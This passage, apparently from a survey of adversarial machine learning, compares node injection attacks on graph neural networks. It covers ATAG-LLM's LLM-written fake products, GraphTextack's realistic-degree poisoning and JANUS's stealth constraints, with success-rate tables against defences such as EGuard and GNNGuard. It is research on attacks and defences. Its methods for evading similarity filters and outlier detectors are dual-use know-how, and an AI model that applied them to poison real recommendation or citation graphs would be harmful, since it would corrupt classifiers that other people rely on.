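*Navigating the Black Box* tests an attack in which the attacker has to write text instead of choosing numbers. In this attack, ATAG-LLM, the attacker prompts a language model (GPT-4o mini) to write the title and description of a fake product. The attacker names the genre and the possible categories to make the text plausible, but asks for text unlike the target's. Some prompts also include examples of real products to imitate or avoid. The attacker generates six candidates, converts them to vectors with the language model BERT, and keeps the one least similar to the target and its most influential neighbours. The attacker identifies those neighbours using a small surrogate model trained on 10% of the test labels.

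The tests used two graphs of Amazon products: Books-History, with 41,551 books, and Fitness-small, with 8,886 fitness items. Each target got 5, 10 or 20 fake products with one link each. These are large numbers for a single target, because the average item in Fitness-small has about eight links. The table gives the percentage of targets whose label changed from right to wrong.

| Graph and model | Fake nodes per target | TDGIA | Random generated text | ATAG-LLM |
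|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books-History, GCN | 5 | 40.43% | 25.60% | 25.12% |
| Books-History, GCN | 20 | 42.71% | 36.72% | 36.23% |
| Books-History, EGuard | 5 | 16.71% | 28.99% | 33.33% |
| Books-History, EGuard | 20 | 17.14% | 43.00% | 51.21% |
| Fitness-small, GCN | 5 | 39.02% | 32.93% | 73.17% |
| Fitness-small, GCN | 20 | 41.34% | 42.28% | 91.06% |
| Fitness-small, EGuard | 5 | 5.12% | 49.59% | 78.86% |
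| Fitness-small, EGuard | 20 | 5.85% | 78.46% | 93.90% |

TDGIA could use any numbers as features, yet it beat ATAG-LLM only against the GCN on Books-History. It also gained almost nothing from four times as many fake nodes. TDGIA was weak partly because the test conditions also left its surrogate with few labels to learn from.

EGuard, the filter that removes links between dissimilar nodes, stopped most of TDGIA's attacks but not attacks that used real text. Descriptions from the same genre probably have fairly similar BERT vectors, even when the language model is prompted to make them different. Random text on the right topic also got past EGuard. Against the GCN on Books-History, random text worked as well as ATAG-LLM's selected text, so the careful prompts added nothing there.

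Turning an existing attack into text can make it much less effective. WTGIA uses TDGIA to choose which words a fake node should contain, then prompts a language model to write text that includes them. With 20 fake nodes, WTGIA succeeded against the GCN on 20.00% of targets in Books-History and 10.37% in Fitness-small, compared with 42.71% and 41.34% for TDGIA itself.

ATAG-LLM was also much less effective when it could link only to a target's neighbours. With ten fake nodes per target on Fitness-small, its success rate fell from 85.77% to 43.50%.

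### Realistic degrees across a whole graph

*GRAPHTEXTACK*, from November 2025, gives fake nodes realistic degrees by drawing each one's number of links from the real nodes' degree distribution. For each fake node, the attack chooses a class and samples features from real nodes of that class, rather than writing new text.

It chooses the links and the class by keeping 30 candidate versions of each fake node, then combining and randomly changing the best ones for up to 50 generations. A candidate scores well if it changes the target model's confidence about nearby nodes and is central in the graph. Centrality mattered little. On WikiCS, a graph of Wikipedia articles, accuracy under the strongest attack was 61.35% with both criteria, 61.97% without centrality and 66.83% without the change in confidence.

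This is a poisoning attack. The target in the table is One-for-All, which combines a GNN with text features from a language model. The figures are test-set accuracies, and the budgets are percentages of the original node count.

| Graph | No attack | GraphTextack, 1% | 3% | 5% | TDGIA, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 80.95% | 73.99% | 65.75% | 62.02% | 66.26% |
| Pubmed | 71.65% | 60.78% | 48.43% | 42.05% | 43.37% |
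| WikiCS | 76.31% | 71.69% | 64.58% | 61.35% | 62.23% |
| ogbn-arxiv | 75.44% | 71.95% | 68.23% | 66.61% | 66.97% |
| ogbn-products (part) | 83.51% | 78.99% | 74.26% | 69.05% | 72.11% |

TDGIA comes within about a point on three of the five graphs. But it also had to use realistic degrees and features sampled from real nodes, and its smooth loss and sine map were not used, so this tests little more than its choice of links.

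When fake nodes have realistic degrees, the percentage of links added is only about twice the percentage of nodes added. On Cora, GraphTextack's 5% budget means 135 fake papers with about 540 links, while Chen and colleagues' test-time attacks used 60 fake papers with 1,200 links. GraphTextack used more than twice as many nodes but less than half as many links, and still lowered accuracy by 19 points. PGD lowered it by 24 points in Chen and colleagues' test, though against mostly defended models trained on clean data.

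On ogbn-arxiv, realistic fake papers did less damage. Injecting nearly 8,500 papers with roughly 117,000 links, a 5% budget, lowered One-for-All's accuracy by nine points. The result depends on the model. A GCN that used text features from a different language model lost 13 points, from 69.53% to 56.46%, and TDGIA lowered its accuracy to 56.65%.

### Stealth beyond similarity to neighbours

HAO keeps a fake node similar to its neighbours, but the node can still have a combination of features that no real node has. Zhang and colleagues tested this on part of ogbn-products with an isolation forest, a standard method for finding outliers. They measured the probability that the detector rates a random fake node as more suspicious than a random real one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. This probability was 0.90 for TDGIA with HAO and 0.48 for JANUS.

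JANUS has two constraints to make its fake nodes look real. The first keeps their features close to those of well-connected real nodes sampled near the target. Zhang and colleagues describe this as matching a distribution, but the formula as printed only requires a fake node to match the closest of the sampled nodes. The second uses a discriminator, a network that learns to tell real parts of the graph from altered ones. The attack scores better when the discriminator can't tell them apart.

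In the test with one node and one link, JANUS raised a GCN's error rate on Cora to 60.7%, while TDGIA raised it to 31.2%. On Citeseer, the error rate was 66.9% with JANUS and 44.2% with TDGIA. Removing both stealth constraints from JANUS lowered its Citeseer result to 43.2%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that stealth makes the attack more effective, whereas HAO usually weakens attacks on undefended models. A simpler explanation is that the constraints help the search. Citeseer has 3,703 features, and staying near real nodes rules out most of the useless feature combinations, much as the pull towards a second class does in TIRBA.

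JANUS also did more damage than TDGIA with HAO against defended models, but with much larger budgets.

| Graph | Fake nodes × links | Added nodes | Defence | TDGIA with HAO | JANUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 1,000 × 2 | 30% | GNNGuard | 49.6% | 60.4% |
| Citeseer | 1,000 × 2 | 30% | FLAG | 47.9% | 50.5% |
| ogbn-products (part) | 2,099 × 7 | 20% | GNNGuard | 90.9% | 93.2% |
| ogbn-products (part) | 2,099 × 7 | 20% | FLAG | 87.3% | 98.1% |

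The last two columns give error rates. Each fake node has few links and plausible features, but a defender who counted the nodes would notice that the graph had grown by 20% or 30%.
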